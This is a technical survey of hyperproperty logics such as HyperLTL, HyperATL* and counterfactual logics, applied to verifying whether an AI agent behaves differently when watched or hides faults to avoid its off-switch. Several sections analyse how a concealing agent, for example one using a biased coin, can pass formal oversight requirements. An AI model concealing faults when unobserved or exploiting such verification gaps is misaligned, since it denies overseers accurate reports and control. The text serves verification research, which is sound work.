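The release operator R is defined by φ R ψ = ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). It requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step where φ holds, or forever if φ never does. The actions must therefore be equal up to and including the first step where the faults differ.

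Whether that step should count depends on when the agent acts. In Finkbeiner's setting, a process chooses its output at each step before it sees that step's input. When the inputs first differ, the process has not yet seen the difference, so it has no reason to act differently. The agent in the fault example sees the fault before it acts, so release is too strict for it. For example, suppose the agent reports when there is a fault and plays a = 1 when there is nothing to report. It ignores the watcher, but its runs 0010 and 1001 differ in both fault and action at the same step, so it violates the release formula.

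For an agent that reacts within the step, the right operator is W, "weak until". The formula φ W ψ requires φ to hold at every step before ψ first holds, or forever if ψ never does:

∀π∀π'. (a_π ↔ a_π') W ¬(f_π ↔ f_π').

This version accepts the reporter, the concealer and the agent that reports only real faults. It still rejects the switcher, whose runs 1010 and 1101 have the same fault and different actions. It also rejects the agent with the difference at step 10, because the actions differ at a step when the faults have been equal so far. The two runs up to that step prove the violation whatever happens afterwards, so the requirement is 2-safety again.

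A mechanical test for mistakes of this kind would be useful, but *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) shows that no algorithm can decide for every HyperLTL formula whether it is hypersafety. For formulas whose quantifiers are all ∀, *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) reduces k-safety to whether an LTL formula is a safety property, which an algorithm can decide. If a formula also uses ∃, looking only at its body can be misleading. For example, the body of generalized noninterference has the form G(...) and is a safety property by itself, but the whole requirement is hyperliveness.

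The repaired formula stops comparing two runs once their faults differ. If the people watching plant a test fault at step 1, the formula lets the agent treat that run differently from every run without an early fault, even if the agent inferred from the planted fault that it was being watched. The formula still compares the run with any unwatched run that has the same faults. If there is none, it does not check the agent's behaviour after step 1.

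All these formulas demand exactly equal actions, but HyperLTL can also tolerate a fixed number of differences. Finkbeiner defines a formula for this to specify error-resistant codes, in which any two code words must differ in enough places. Applied to the agent's actions, Ham(0) is G(a_π ↔ a_π'), and each further difference adds one layer:

Ham(d) = (a_π ↔ a_π') W (¬(a_π ↔ a_π') ∧ X Ham(d − 1)).

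Ham(d) is true when the actions differ in at most d steps. The actions agree until some step where they differ, and from the next step on they may differ in at most d − 1 more steps.

### One moment for all runs

A HyperLTL formula has a fixed number of variables for runs, while a system may have infinitely many runs. Suppose that operators want to replace an agent's software at a time fixed in advance, so there must be one step at which the agent is idle in every run. The formula ∀π. F idle_π is too weak, because each run could be idle at a different time. The formula ∀π∀π'. F(idle_π ∧ idle_π') is also too weak, because it only requires every two runs to be idle together at some step. A system satisfies it if it has three runs, the first idle only at steps 1 and 2, the second only at steps 2 and 3, and the third only at steps 1 and 3, but the agent is not idle in all three runs at any step.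 The corresponding formula with three variables rules out this system but not a similar one with four runs.

Finkbeiner describes this kind of requirement as a common deadline and reports that HyperLTL cannot express it. The limit applies when the fact must be true in every run at the same step. If the fact only has to have become true by some common step, HyperLTL does have a formula:

∃π∀π'. F q_π ∧ (¬q_π U q_π').

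It requires that q eventually becomes true in some run π and that q becomes true no later in any other run, so the time at which q becomes true in π, the slowest run, is a deadline for all the others.

The same limitation applies to some statements about knowledge. In logics of knowledge, an observer knows something at a given step if it is true at that step in every run that has looked the same to her so far. An observer who sees only a clock cannot tell any two runs apart, so she knows that the agent is idle at a given step only if it is idle at that step in every run. "She will eventually know that the agent is idle" is therefore equivalent to the operators' requirement. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) uses a requirement of this form to prove that HyperLTL cannot express some statements about knowledge, even for finite Kripke structures.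 Conversely, the logic of knowledge studied in the paper cannot express everything that HyperLTL can, because it cannot follow several runs through time together.

The logic HyperQPTL removes this limit by adding quantifiers over facts that belong to no run. Such a fact is a pattern of true and false over the steps, and a formula can choose the pattern before it considers any runs. The operators' requirement becomes

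∃d ∀π. F d ∧ G(d → idle_π).

Here d marks at least one step, and the agent is idle at every marked step in every run. According to Finkbeiner, HyperQPTL can express the usual temporal logic of knowledge, and checking a finite system against a HyperQPTL formula is still possible in principle.

Clarkson and colleagues claimed in 2014 that HyperLTL itself covers such a logic of knowledge. The two results are compatible because they use different semantics. Clarkson and colleagues allow a formula to mention facts that do not occur in the system, and these facts can follow any pattern. A run variable can then serve the same purpose as d. Bozzelli and colleagues make this point about HyperCTL*, a larger logic from the same 2014 paper, and use the narrower semantics for their own proof.

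### Runs that branch midway

HyperCTL* allows quantifiers inside the temporal operators. A new variable then stands for a path that shares its past with the most recently chosen one and may branch off from the current step. Clarkson and colleagues illustrate this with a program that makes two free choices in turn and then shows a bit. The bit depends only on the first choice, so a low observer can infer the first choice but not the second. The formula

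∀π. X ∀π'. X(l_π ↔ l_π')

expresses this by choosing π' after the first choice has been made, so that π and π' can differ only in the second. There is no equivalent HyperLTL formula, because HyperLTL selects all its runs at the start.

For an AI agent, this makes it possible to compare two continuations of the same history, such as one in which the watcher stays and one in which she leaves. But HyperCTL* does not overcome the obstacle with knowledge, because under the narrower semantics it still cannot relate an unlimited number of runs at one step. Bozzelli and colleagues therefore add operators for the past and a quantifier that can pick any run from the beginning, and show that the extended logic covers both HyperCTL* and their logic of knowledge.

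### Runs that progress at different speeds

HyperLTL compares step 5 of one run with step 5 of another, even if the same events happen at different steps. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a small program that reads a secret bit and then takes one of two branches. Both branches update the output in the same way, but one first writes to an internal variable, so its update comes one step later. If the secret starts out the same, the outputs go through the same sequence of values in every run. The program therefore meets Zdancewic and Myers's original definition of observational determinism but violates the HyperLTL version, because the outputs differ for one step.

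The formulas above would similarly reject an agent that writes an extra log entry whenever someone is watching, even if all its later actions were the same and only came one step later.

Whether they should reject it depends on whether timing counts as behaviour. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that only counts a secret number down to zero. Its output leaks nothing, but anyone who can time the program learns about the number. If an agent's overseers care how quickly it works, a delay that depends on the watcher is a violation, and the step-by-step comparison is the right one.

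Where timing doesn't matter, the runs need to be realigned before the comparison. Asynchronous HyperLTL does this with stutterings, which are copies of a run in which some steps repeat. Write β ▸ π when β is a stuttering of π. Beutner and Finkbeiner state observational determinism as

∀π∀π' ∃β ▸ π ∃β' ▸ π'. (l_β ↔ l_β') → G(o_β ↔ o_β').

For any two runs, there must be a way to slow each down so that their outputs match at every step. In the example program, repeating one step of the faster run is enough.

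Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez (2021), in *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL*, propose two other logics for the same problem. Stuttering HyperLTL skips the steps at which nothing relevant changes, and the formula specifies what is relevant. Context HyperLTL has operators that move only some runs forward while the others wait. For each of these three logics, no algorithm can check every formula, even on finite systems, but algorithms can handle restricted versions. HyperLTL itself is sometimes enough if we change the system model instead of the logic. Clarkson and colleagues let the system pause at any step and compare only pairs of runs whose low variables change at the same steps.

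## Requirements of the form "for every run there is another run"

The observation requirement compares every pair of an agent's runs, so an agent that tosses a coin to decide between reporting and concealing violates it. When there is a fault and nobody is watching, this agent can produce either 1001 or 1010, even though the difference isn't due to the watcher.

Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for a security requirement to tolerate unpredictable choices. The order in which a computer runs its tasks may vary without depending on any secret. Designers also often don't know the exact probability of an event in a system, and can then model it as something that may or may not happen.

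The usual repair is to require one matching run instead of requiring all runs to match. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, state Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference both ways. Both versions compare any given run with the runs that execute only the low users' commands from it, in the same order. The all-pairs version requires every one of these runs to give the low users the same outputs as the original run, while the weaker version requires only one that does, called a witness run. The two versions are equivalent on a deterministic machine, where a sequence of commands has only one possible run, but they differ once a command can have several results.

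### Noninference

The simplest requirement of this kind is noninference, which Finkbeiner credits to McLean (1994). For a high input h, a low input l and a low output o, it is

∀π∃π'. G(¬h_π' ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π') ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π')).

In words, for every run π there is a run π' in which the high input is always off and the low input and output are the same as in π at every step. "Off" is a dummy value that stands for the absence of high activity. Whatever a low observer sees could therefore have happened without any high activity.

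For the observation requirement, h is the watcher w, l is the fault f and o is the action a. For every run, there must then be an unwatched run with the same values of f and a. The coin-tossing agent passes because it can take either action in any situation. The switcher fails because it reports a fault in the watched run 1101 but never reports one when unwatched.

Noninference is too weak for this purpose, though. An agent that always reports when watched and tosses the coin when unwatched satisfies it, because each watched run has a witness, an unwatched run in which the coin came up "report". This agent conceals things only when unwatched, and noninference permits that because it requires only that every behaviour be possible when the agent is unwatched. Making "watched" the dummy value would rule out this agent, but it would still allow one that always reports when unwatched and tosses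 the coin when watched.

### Generalized noninterference

Generalized noninterference, which McCullough introduced in the 1980s, has no dummy value:

∀π∀π'∃π''. G((h_π ↔ h_π'') ∧ (l_π' ↔ l_π'') ∧ (o_π' ↔ o_π'')).

The requirement is that for any two runs π and π' there is a third run π'' with the high input of π and the low input and output of π'. Any possible low behaviour must therefore be possible with every high input. The agent that tosses its coin only when unwatched now fails this requirement. Let π be a watched run and π' an unwatched run in which the agent conceals a fault. Then π'' would have to be a watched run in which the agent conceals a fault, but the agent has no such run.

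Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, show how this differs from an all-pairs requirement in a model of a conference that reviews articles. One reviewer must not learn anything about the articles assigned only to others. Reviews are the inputs, and the editor's decisions are the outputs. Macedo and Pacheco tried three editors:

- The first always takes the most favourable recommendation that an article received. Both the all-pairs requirement and generalized noninterference hold.
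- The second picks freely among the recommendations for that article. The all-pairs requirement fails. In the counterexample, an article has one "accept" and one "major revision", and the editor picks differently in two runs. Generalized noninterference still holds, because the choice does not depend on any other article.
- The third picks from the recommendations for all articles. Now generalized noninterference fails too. If an article with only rejections gets accepted, some other article must have had an "accept", so the decision reveals something about confidential reviews.

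When the inputs are correlated, an agent can fail the formula even though its actions don't depend on whether it is watched. Suppose that people watch the agent only when there is a fault. Given the reporter's runs 1101 and 0000, generalized noninterference requires a run in which the agent is watched and there is no fault. No such run occurs, so the reporter fails. Restricting the requirement to pairs of runs with the same low input avoids this.

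Noce (2014) raises a different objection in *Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes*. He argues that a definition for nondeterministic systems should be no weaker than the 1982 definition when the system is deterministic. His own definition agrees with the 1982 one on deterministic machines, and he shows that generalized noninterference is weaker than his.

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean calls security properties of this kind "possibilistic" and describes each by rules that combine a system's runs into another run the system must have. Clarkson and Schneider prove that all such requirements are hyperliveness properties, so no finite set of logs can show that a system violates one.

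### Choosing the witness with hindsight

In these formulas, the choice of a witness may depend on the whole of the other run, including its infinite future. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Hyperliveness*, give a small example:

∀π∃π'. (X a_π) ↔ a_π'.

For every run π there must be a run π' in which a is true now exactly when a is true at the next step of π. A system that can produce any sequence of values for a satisfies this. But if one player reveals π a step at a time while another builds π' at the same pace, the second player must choose a value for a before seeing the next step of π, and the first player can then make that value wrong.

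Seeing a few steps ahead is not always enough. In another of their examples, the first step of π' has to match whether the first position where π does not produce a is even or odd, and that position may be arbitrarily far in the future. A witness exists for every π, but a player who sees only a fixed number of steps ahead cannot be sure of building it.

The same thing can happen with an AI agent. Suppose that there is always a fault and that the agent secretly tosses a coin at step 1, learns at step 2 whether anyone is watching, and acts at step 3. After tails it conceals the fault exactly when it is unwatched, and after heads exactly when it is watched. This agent satisfies generalized noninterference because, whether or not anyone is watching, one side of the coin leads it to conceal the fault and the other leads it not to. But the witness must have the right toss at step 1, and which toss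 is right depends on later steps of the other two runs.

Hindsight does no harm for secrecy. An observer who sees the agent conceal a fault can explain it either way, even though nobody could have picked the explanation in advance. Hindsight matters more when the question is what somebody could have brought about, since people and agents choose step by step. It also makes these formulas harder to check, and some tools add "prophecy variables", which predict parts of the other run.

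### Losing the witness

Refinement can remove a witness but keep the runs that need it, as it did when a fixed rule replaced the agent's coin flip. Lamport and Schneider can say in general only that a requirement demanding witnesses carries over to an equivalent system, one with exactly the same runs.

Developers of language models routinely remove runs. Suppose a model conceals a fault with probability 0.6 when unwatched and 0.4 when watched, and always reports when there is no fault. When there is a fault, the model can either conceal or report it, whether or not it is watched, so it satisfies generalized noninterference. If its developers then make it always take its most probable action, it becomes the switcher and no longer satisfies generalized noninterference.

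Clarkson and colleagues make a related point about the program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. They say the program may be acceptable if something neutral makes the choice in a way that leaves both outputs equally likely, but an adversary who can influence the choice can use the program to leak the secret. An AI agent that might be untrustworthy makes the choices itself, so an evaluator has little reason to assume that it makes them neutrally.

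### An overseer who makes mistakes

In the fault example, people press the off-switch exactly when there is a fault and the agent reports it. Real overseers sometimes miss a reported fault (m = 1) or press the switch by mistake (e = 1). Then p = 1 if e = 1, or if f = 1, a = 0 and m = 0. The watcher's presence w still doesn't affect the switch, so we can ignore it here.

One way to ask whether an agent influences its switch is to compare its runs with those of the reporter. An all-pairs comparison would require any two runs with the same f, one from each agent, to have the same p. With this overseer, even the reporter would fail a comparison with itself, since a reported fault sometimes leads to a press and sometimes doesn't. The comparison with witnesses consists of two requirements:

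- No new outcomes: every run of the agent has a reporter run with the same f and p.
- No lost outcomes: every reporter run has a run of the agent with the same f and p.

To write these in HyperLTL, put the runs of both agents into one system and add a fact r that becomes true in the reporter's runs and stays false in the other agent's. "No new outcomes" is then

∀π∃π'. F r_π' ∧ G((f_π ↔ f_π') ∧ (p_π ↔ p_π')).

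Here π also ranges over the reporter's own runs, but for each of those we can take π' to be π itself. Replacing F r_π' with G ¬r_π' gives the requirement "no lost outcomes".

When there is no fault, a press can only be a mistake, so the reporter and the concealer have the same possible outcomes. The table therefore lists the possible values of p only for when there is a fault, and shows whether the concealer meets each requirement.

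| Overseer's possible errors | Reporter: p with a fault | Concealer: p with a fault | No new outcomes | No lost outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | fails | fails |
| Misses only | 0 or 1 | 0 | passes | fails |
| False presses only | 1 | 0 or 1 | fails | passes |
| Both | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | passes | passes |

Suppose the overseer never misses a report but sometimes presses by mistake. The concealer then fails "no new outcomes", because it has a run with a fault and no press, which the reporter never has. It passes "no lost outcomes", because a mistaken press can follow a concealed fault. Now suppose she misses some reports but never presses by mistake. The concealer passes "no new outcomes", because the reporter also has runs with a fault and no press. It fails "no lost outcomes", because the reporter has runs in which a fault leads to a press and the concealer has none. Each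 requirement alone would therefore accept the concealer with one kind of overseer.

When both errors are possible, every agent meets both requirements, including the concealer. This is because a press and no press are both possible whatever the agent does, whether or not there is a fault.

### Possible and probable

The concealer's effect on the switch is still very large. Let the overseer miss a report with probability 0.1 and press by mistake with probability 0.01, independently of each other. When the reporter reports a fault, the switch stays unpressed only if she misses the report and also makes no mistaken press. The probability of a press given a fault is therefore

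1 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.901.

Under the concealer, only a mistake can lead to a press, so the probability of a press is 0.01. Concealment makes a press about ninety times less likely, but the concealer satisfies the formulas because they depend on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are.

More reliable overseers would not help as long as both errors remained possible. The concealer would still pass if each error had a probability of one in a million, even though a fault would then almost always lead to a press under the reporter and almost never under the concealer. The concealer fails both requirements only if both probabilities are exactly zero. A modeller could make the formulas useful again by treating very rare errors as impossible, but the guarantee would then cover only runs without such errors. That would exclude too many runs if the overseer misses one report in ten.

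The observation requirement has the same weakness. The agent that secretly tosses a coin before it learns whether it is being watched passes generalized noninterference whether the coin is fair or comes up tails 99% of the time. With the biased coin, it conceals 99% of faults when unwatched and 1% when watched, so it behaves nearly like the switcher.

A program can leak information even when it chooses among its options with equal probability. If the program that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit picks each option with probability one third, its output equals the secret two thirds of the time. Both outputs are possible for either value of the secret, but anyone who sees the output can guess the secret better than before.

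Clarkson and Schneider also describe a probabilistic version of noninterference, which requires every low behaviour to have the same probability from any two starting states that look alike to a low observer. To check a requirement like this, an evaluator needs to know which runs of a system are possible and how probable they are.

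## Which alternative run a counterfactual refers to

The requirements so far either compare a run with all the others or require that a matching run exist. Someone who investigates an incident usually asks about one particular alternative. Suppose the concealer hides a fault and nobody presses the off-switch. The investigator asks whether someone would have pressed it if the agent had reported the fault. If the overseer misses some reports, some runs with a reported fault end in a press and others don't, so the answer depends on which of these runs we take as the alternative.

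### The closest runs

The standard account of counterfactuals comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who evaluated them in the worlds most similar to the actual one. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) applies his account to runs. The statement "if φ had held, ψ would have held" is true of a run when ψ holds in all the most similar runs in which φ holds. With "might" in place of "would", ψ needs to hold in at least one of them.

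Their example is an elevator with three floors that keeps moving up from the bottom floor to the middle and back down. If it had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor, because it gets there wherever in the run the extra upward move comes. It might have been there two steps after the start, but it isn't true that it would have been, because the two upward moves could also have come later.

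If φ holds in no run, every "would" statement is true and every "might" statement is false. The concealer's own runs contain no reports, so if we search only those runs, it is true both that someone would have pressed the switch after a report and that nobody would have. We therefore have to search a larger set of runs, in which the agent can take any action.

### When no run is closest

When runs are infinite, there may be no alternative run closest to the actual one. Suppose an agent reports at every step forever, and we ask what would have happened if it had at some point stopped for good. A run in which it stops at step 10 is closer to the actual run than one in which it stops at step 5, and stopping later always gives a closer run.

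Lewis rejected the assumption that closest runs always exist, known as the limit assumption. His definition of "would" instead requires a run with φ such that every run with φ that is at least as close also has ψ. For example, if the agent had stopped for good, it would still have reported at step 3, because every run at least as close as the one that stops at step 10 includes that report.

The same argument works for step 4, step 5 and every later step, so the definition implies, for each step, that the agent would still have reported then. But no run in which the agent stops for good has a report at every step.

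### Closeness relates three runs

To use any of this, we need to define closeness. Finkbeiner and Siber choose a set X of facts to track and compare changes. A run π₁ is at least as close to the actual run π as π₂ is if every tracked change from π to π₁ is also a change from π to π₂, at the same step:

C(π, π₁, π₂) = G ⋀_{x∈X} (¬(x_π ↔ x_π₁) → ¬(x_π ↔ x_π₂)).

Closeness is therefore itself a comparison of three runs, and an ordinary temporal formula can express it.

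Under this relation, some runs are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as close as the other. In the elevator example, one run changes only the second move and another changes only the fourth, so neither set of changes contains the other. Lewis's definition assumes that any two runs are comparable, and it can give wrong results when they aren't. We could pick the run with the changed second move as the threshold and conclude that the elevator would have been at the top two steps after the start. The run with the changed fourth move is a counterexample, but the definition excludes it because it isn't at least as close as the threshold.

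Finkbeiner and Siber therefore add a stronger "would", which requires a threshold at least as close as each run with φ. If φ(π₁) means that φ holds in run π₁, the statement is true of π when

∀π₁∃π₂∀π₃. φ(π₁) → (C(π, π₂, π₁) ∧ φ(π₂) ∧ ((C(π, π₃, π₂) ∧ φ(π₃)) → ψ(π₃))).

Here π₂ is the threshold. When all runs are comparable, the condition agrees with Lewis's definition. If φ and ψ are LTL formulas, it is a HyperLTL formula with two quantifier alternations.

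Finkbeiner and Siber allow φ and ψ to come from QPTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over facts, and translate the counterfactuals into HyperQPTL. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether such a statement is true of a given run if the run ends in a repeating loop and QPTL can express both closeness and the set of runs to search. Because a counterfactual is a statement about one run, an algorithm can also decide whether any run satisfies it by checking it against a system that contains every possible run. The corresponding problem for HyperQPTL itself is undecidable. No fixed tower of exponentials bounds their method's worst-case running time.

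### The rejected applicant

The answer to a counterfactual question can depend on which features of the runs are compared to judge closeness. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) gives an example in which a recruiter and an applicant, who stands for a stream of different people, meet in repeated rounds. In each round, the applicant applies with a job and a gender, and the recruiter independently chooses which job and gender to hire. The applicant gets an offer if both match.

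Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. How close two runs are depends on both her choices and the recruiter's, so in the closest run where she applies for sales, the recruiter still wants a woman for sales and offers her the job.

The explainability requirement is that whenever the applicant gets no offer, she knows some pair of attributes that might have led to one. As in the logics of knowledge described earlier, what she knows depends on what she has seen so far. The system meets the requirement if she can see the recruiter's choice after each round, but not if the choice stays hidden. Without seeing it, she cannot rule out that the recruiter wanted an accountant, in which case applying for sales would not have helped.

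If closeness depended only on the applicant's choices, runs that differed only in the recruiter's choice would be equally close. An offer might then have followed any application, and the system would meet the requirement even if the recruiter's choice were hidden and the applicant learned nothing.

Closeness can also differ between agents. Finkbeiner and Siber suggest excluding runs that change the applicant's gender, so that explanations mention only things she could have done differently. This makes the requirement harder to meet, because no change of job helps her if the recruiter wanted a man.

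The logic in this paper allows counterfactuals, knowledge and temporal operators to be nested. Finkbeiner and Siber translate it into a first-order logic that can refer to the same step in different runs, which gives an algorithm for checking any finite system. The algorithm's worst-case running time exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials, but this is already true with only knowledge and temporal operators.

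### Structural causal models and actual causes

A structural causal model gives the alternative run directly, without a search for the closest one. Each variable is either a background variable, whose value comes from outside the model, or has its own equation. In the fault example with an unreliable overseer, the background variables are the fault f, the watcher w, the overseer's miss m and the mistaken press e. The agent's rule is the equation for a, and the overseer's behaviour is the equation for p. To find what would have happened if the agent had reported, we replace the equation for a with a = 0, keep all the background values and recompute p. There is only one alternative, so "would" and "might" give the same answer.

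Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models to define an actual cause, meaning what caused an effect on a particular occasion. In Halpern's later version, a set of values is an actual cause under three conditions:

- The values and the effect both occurred.
- Some change to those values removes the effect, possibly while other variables stay at their actual values.
- No smaller set of values meets the other two conditions.

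The variables that stay at their actual values form a contingency. In *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022) show why contingencies are necessary, using a system that leaks a secret. A high input at either of the first two steps switches the low output off for one step, but if the input is high at both steps, only the first has an effect. A checking tool finds a violation of observational determinism between a run with no high inputs and a run with high inputs at both steps.

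Removing the first high input from the second run isn't enough to remove the violation, because the other high input then switches the low output off one step later. Since that input had no effect in the actual run, a contingency keeps the later low output at its actual value, and the two runs then agree. The first high input is therefore an actual cause by itself. Without contingencies, the explanation would have to include both inputs.

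The run with the contingency isn't a possible run of the original system. To produce it, Coenen and colleagues build a chain of copies of the system, one for each step of the counterexample, with extra inputs that reset chosen outputs to their recorded values. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Collect the inputs that forced the system's transitions in the counterexample, along with those that directly affect whether the formula holds.
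2. Try sets of these inputs, smallest first. Flip every input in the set and check whether the violation disappears.
3. If it doesn't, search for a contingency that makes it disappear.

The algorithm handles formulas whose quantifiers are all ∀. On six test cases it took between 55 milliseconds and about 1.5 seconds to find all the minimal causes. An earlier tool, HyperVis, highlights only facts that appear in the formula, so it missed the secret input.

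The same thing matters for the switcher, because the observation requirement doesn't mention the watcher. In the switcher's violating pair of runs, 1010 and 1101, flipping w in either run makes the actions equal, so the watcher's absence in one run and her presence in the other are both actual causes. The fault in either run is also an actual cause, because removing it from one run leaves the two runs with different faults, and the formula then no longer compares their actions. An investigator therefore still has to pick out which of these causes matters.

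Actual causes also differ from sufficient reasons, which are facts that are enough to produce an outcome. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) recall an example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it. Only her throw is the actual cause, but either throw would have been enough to break the bottle, so each is a minimal sufficient reason. They suggest using actual causes to assign blame and sufficient reasons to find out how to reproduce the outcome.

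### Would someone have pressed the switch?

In the concealer's run, there is a fault, the agent conceals it, and nobody presses the switch. We can infer that e = 0, because a mistaken press would have been visible. We can't infer anything about m from this run, because there was no report to miss. The table gives the answers for the closest runs in which the agent reports.

| Facts that closeness tracks | Actual m | Press in the closest runs | Someone would have pressed | Someone might have pressed |
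|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, a, e, m | 0 | yes | true | true |
| f, a, e, m | 1 | no | false | false |
| f, a, e | 0 or 1 | yes in some, no in others | false | true |
| f, a, e, p | 0 or 1 | no | false | false |

If closeness depends on m, the closest runs keep m at its actual value and the overseer stays as she was, as in a structural causal model. The report would then have led to a press if and only if she was going to notice it. If m can vary freely, runs in which she notices the report and runs in which she misses it are equally close, so a press might have followed, but we can't say that it would have.

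Closeness shouldn't track p, because whether she presses is a consequence of the other facts. If it does, a run in which she misses the report counts as closer than one in which she notices it and presses, because p stays 0. The report then appears to make no difference, even if she was certain to notice it. The hiring example avoids this problem because closeness there doesn't track the offer.

With the earlier error rates, a report would have led to a press in this run with probability 0.9, slightly below the reporter's 0.901 because e stays at 0.

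The difference is small because the concealer's behaviour doesn't depend on m. Suppose instead that one agent conceals a fault only when the overseer would miss a report anyway, and a second conceals it only when she would notice one. Both can produce the concealer's run. If m keeps its value, a report would have changed nothing in the first agent's run but would have led to a press in the second's. If m is free, the answers for the two agents are the same. Yet given a fault, the probability of a press is 0.901 with the first agent, the same as with the reporter, and only 0.01 with the second, the same as with the concealer.

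### What the model has to record

The question about the concealer has a definite answer only if the model includes a variable for the overseer's state that has a value even when no report arrives. This variable could be whether she is at her desk, if she notices every report when she is there and none when she isn't. If m = 1 instead means only that a report arrived and she missed it, then m is 0 in every run with a concealed fault, and keeping m fixed always implies that she would have pressed, however often she misses reports.

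An unrecorded chance event can also leave an outcome without a cause. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) defines causes as temporal properties of a system's inputs. Under this definition, an effect has no cause if the same inputs could also have led to a run without it. Suppose the inputs are the fault and the agent's action, and the model allows mistaken presses without recording what produces them. The same fault and concealment could then have ended in a press, so nothing, including the concealment, counts as a cause of the missing press. If m and e are also inputs and both are 0, the cause of the missing press is that the agent conceals the fault and nobody presses by mistake.

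The agent's own random choices need variables too. The agent in the earlier example secretly tosses a coin when there is a fault. After tails it conceals the fault only if unwatched, and after heads only if watched. With a fair coin, it conceals half of all faults whether or not anyone is watching. But if the toss is recorded as a variable and held fixed, the agent would have acted differently in every run with a fault had the watcher's presence been reversed. If the toss is free to vary, the agent might have acted either way.

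## Logics that compare what agents can bring about

The comparisons so far have been between runs of a given agent, or between a particular run and one alternative. Before deploying an agent, an evaluator may also want to know what it could do to its off-switch, regardless of the rule it follows or how people respond. Logics for such questions model the system as a game and compare what the players can achieve.

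### Games, strategies and coalitions

The usual model is a concurrent game structure, which has labelled states, like a Kripke structure, and finite sets of agents and actions. At each step all the agents choose an action at the same time, and a transition function gives the single state that follows from their choices. The model has no chance events, so modellers who need them add another agent to make the chance moves.

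A strategy is a function that gives an action for every finite history of states. If every agent has a strategy, only one run can result, and this run is called a play.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's alternating-time temporal logic (ATL*) describes what a coalition of agents can achieve in such a game. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in A have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other agents do. The formula ⟦A⟧ψ means that A cannot avoid ψ, because whatever strategies its agents follow, ψ holds in some resulting play.

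Suppose there is always a fault, the agent first reports or conceals it, and the overseer then presses the off-switch or waits. The formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩ F p is true, since she can always press. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G ¬p is false, since neither of the agent's actions prevents her from pressing. The agent may still influence whether she presses, for instance if she presses only after a report. Expressing this influence requires comparing the play after a report with the play after concealment.

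ATL* cannot make this comparison because each nested quantifier starts a new play and drops the previous one. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ therefore means the same as ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ.

### Naming the plays

*A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2021) introduces HyperATL*, which solves this by naming each play. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ is true if the agents in A have strategies such that every play that can result satisfies φ when π stands for it. Later parts of the formula can then refer to that play as π. The quantifier becomes ∀π when A is empty and ∃π when A contains every agent, so HyperLTL is a special case of HyperATL*.

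Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, give an example with a scheduler and two workers. Work can start only if the scheduler grants it and at least one worker asks for it. If both ask, it starts at the next step, and if only one asks, it starts a step later. With w for "work is under way", the following formula compares all three agents with a coalition that lacks the second worker:

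⟨⟨sched, W1, W2⟩⟩π. ⟦sched, W1⟧π'. ¬w_π' U (¬w_π' ∧ w_π).

The formula means that the three agents together can start work strictly sooner than the scheduler and the first worker can guarantee. It is true because those two can guarantee only the slower start.

### Choosing the witness step by step

In generalized noninterference, the choice of a witness run can depend on the entire future of the other runs. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe a system that satisfies the property for this reason, even though it leaks information. A scheduler hands each secret number to one of two subprograms. The first leaks information unless the number is even, and the second leaks information unless it is odd. Because the witness run can be chosen when all the numbers are already known, there is always one in which every number goes to the subprogram that won't leak. A real scheduler has to choose a subprogram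 before it sees the next number, so it can't prevent leaks.

HyperATL* can require a strategy instead of a witness. Let one agent, H, choose the high inputs and another, N, make the system's internal choices. Leaving out low inputs, strategic noninterference is

∀π. ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π'. G(o_π ↔ o_π').

For every run π, N must be able to reproduce the outputs of π in a second run π', whatever H does in π'. N's choices can depend on all of π, but not on what H will do later in π'. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) prove in *HyperATL* that any system that meets this requirement also satisfies generalized noninterference, provided every input is possible at every step. The scheduler is a counterexample to the converse.

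The difference also matters for the agent that secretly tosses a coin before it learns whether anyone is watching. After tails it conceals a fault only if unwatched, and after heads only if watched. This agent satisfies generalized noninterference but fails the strategic version, in which N chooses the toss and H decides whether to watch. Let π be a run in which the agent conceals a fault. H can watch if N chooses tails and stay away if N chooses heads. The agent reports the fault in both cases, so N cannot reproduce π.

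The agent fails however biased the coin is. This is the right result if the coin almost always comes up tails, because the agent then behaves nearly like the switcher. But the agent also fails with a fair coin, when its action reveals nothing about the watcher. An agent that behaves nearly like the switcher can pass if it makes its random choice only after learning whether it is being watched, because N can then copy the action from π in either case. Choosing the witness step by step therefore can't replace comparing probabilities.

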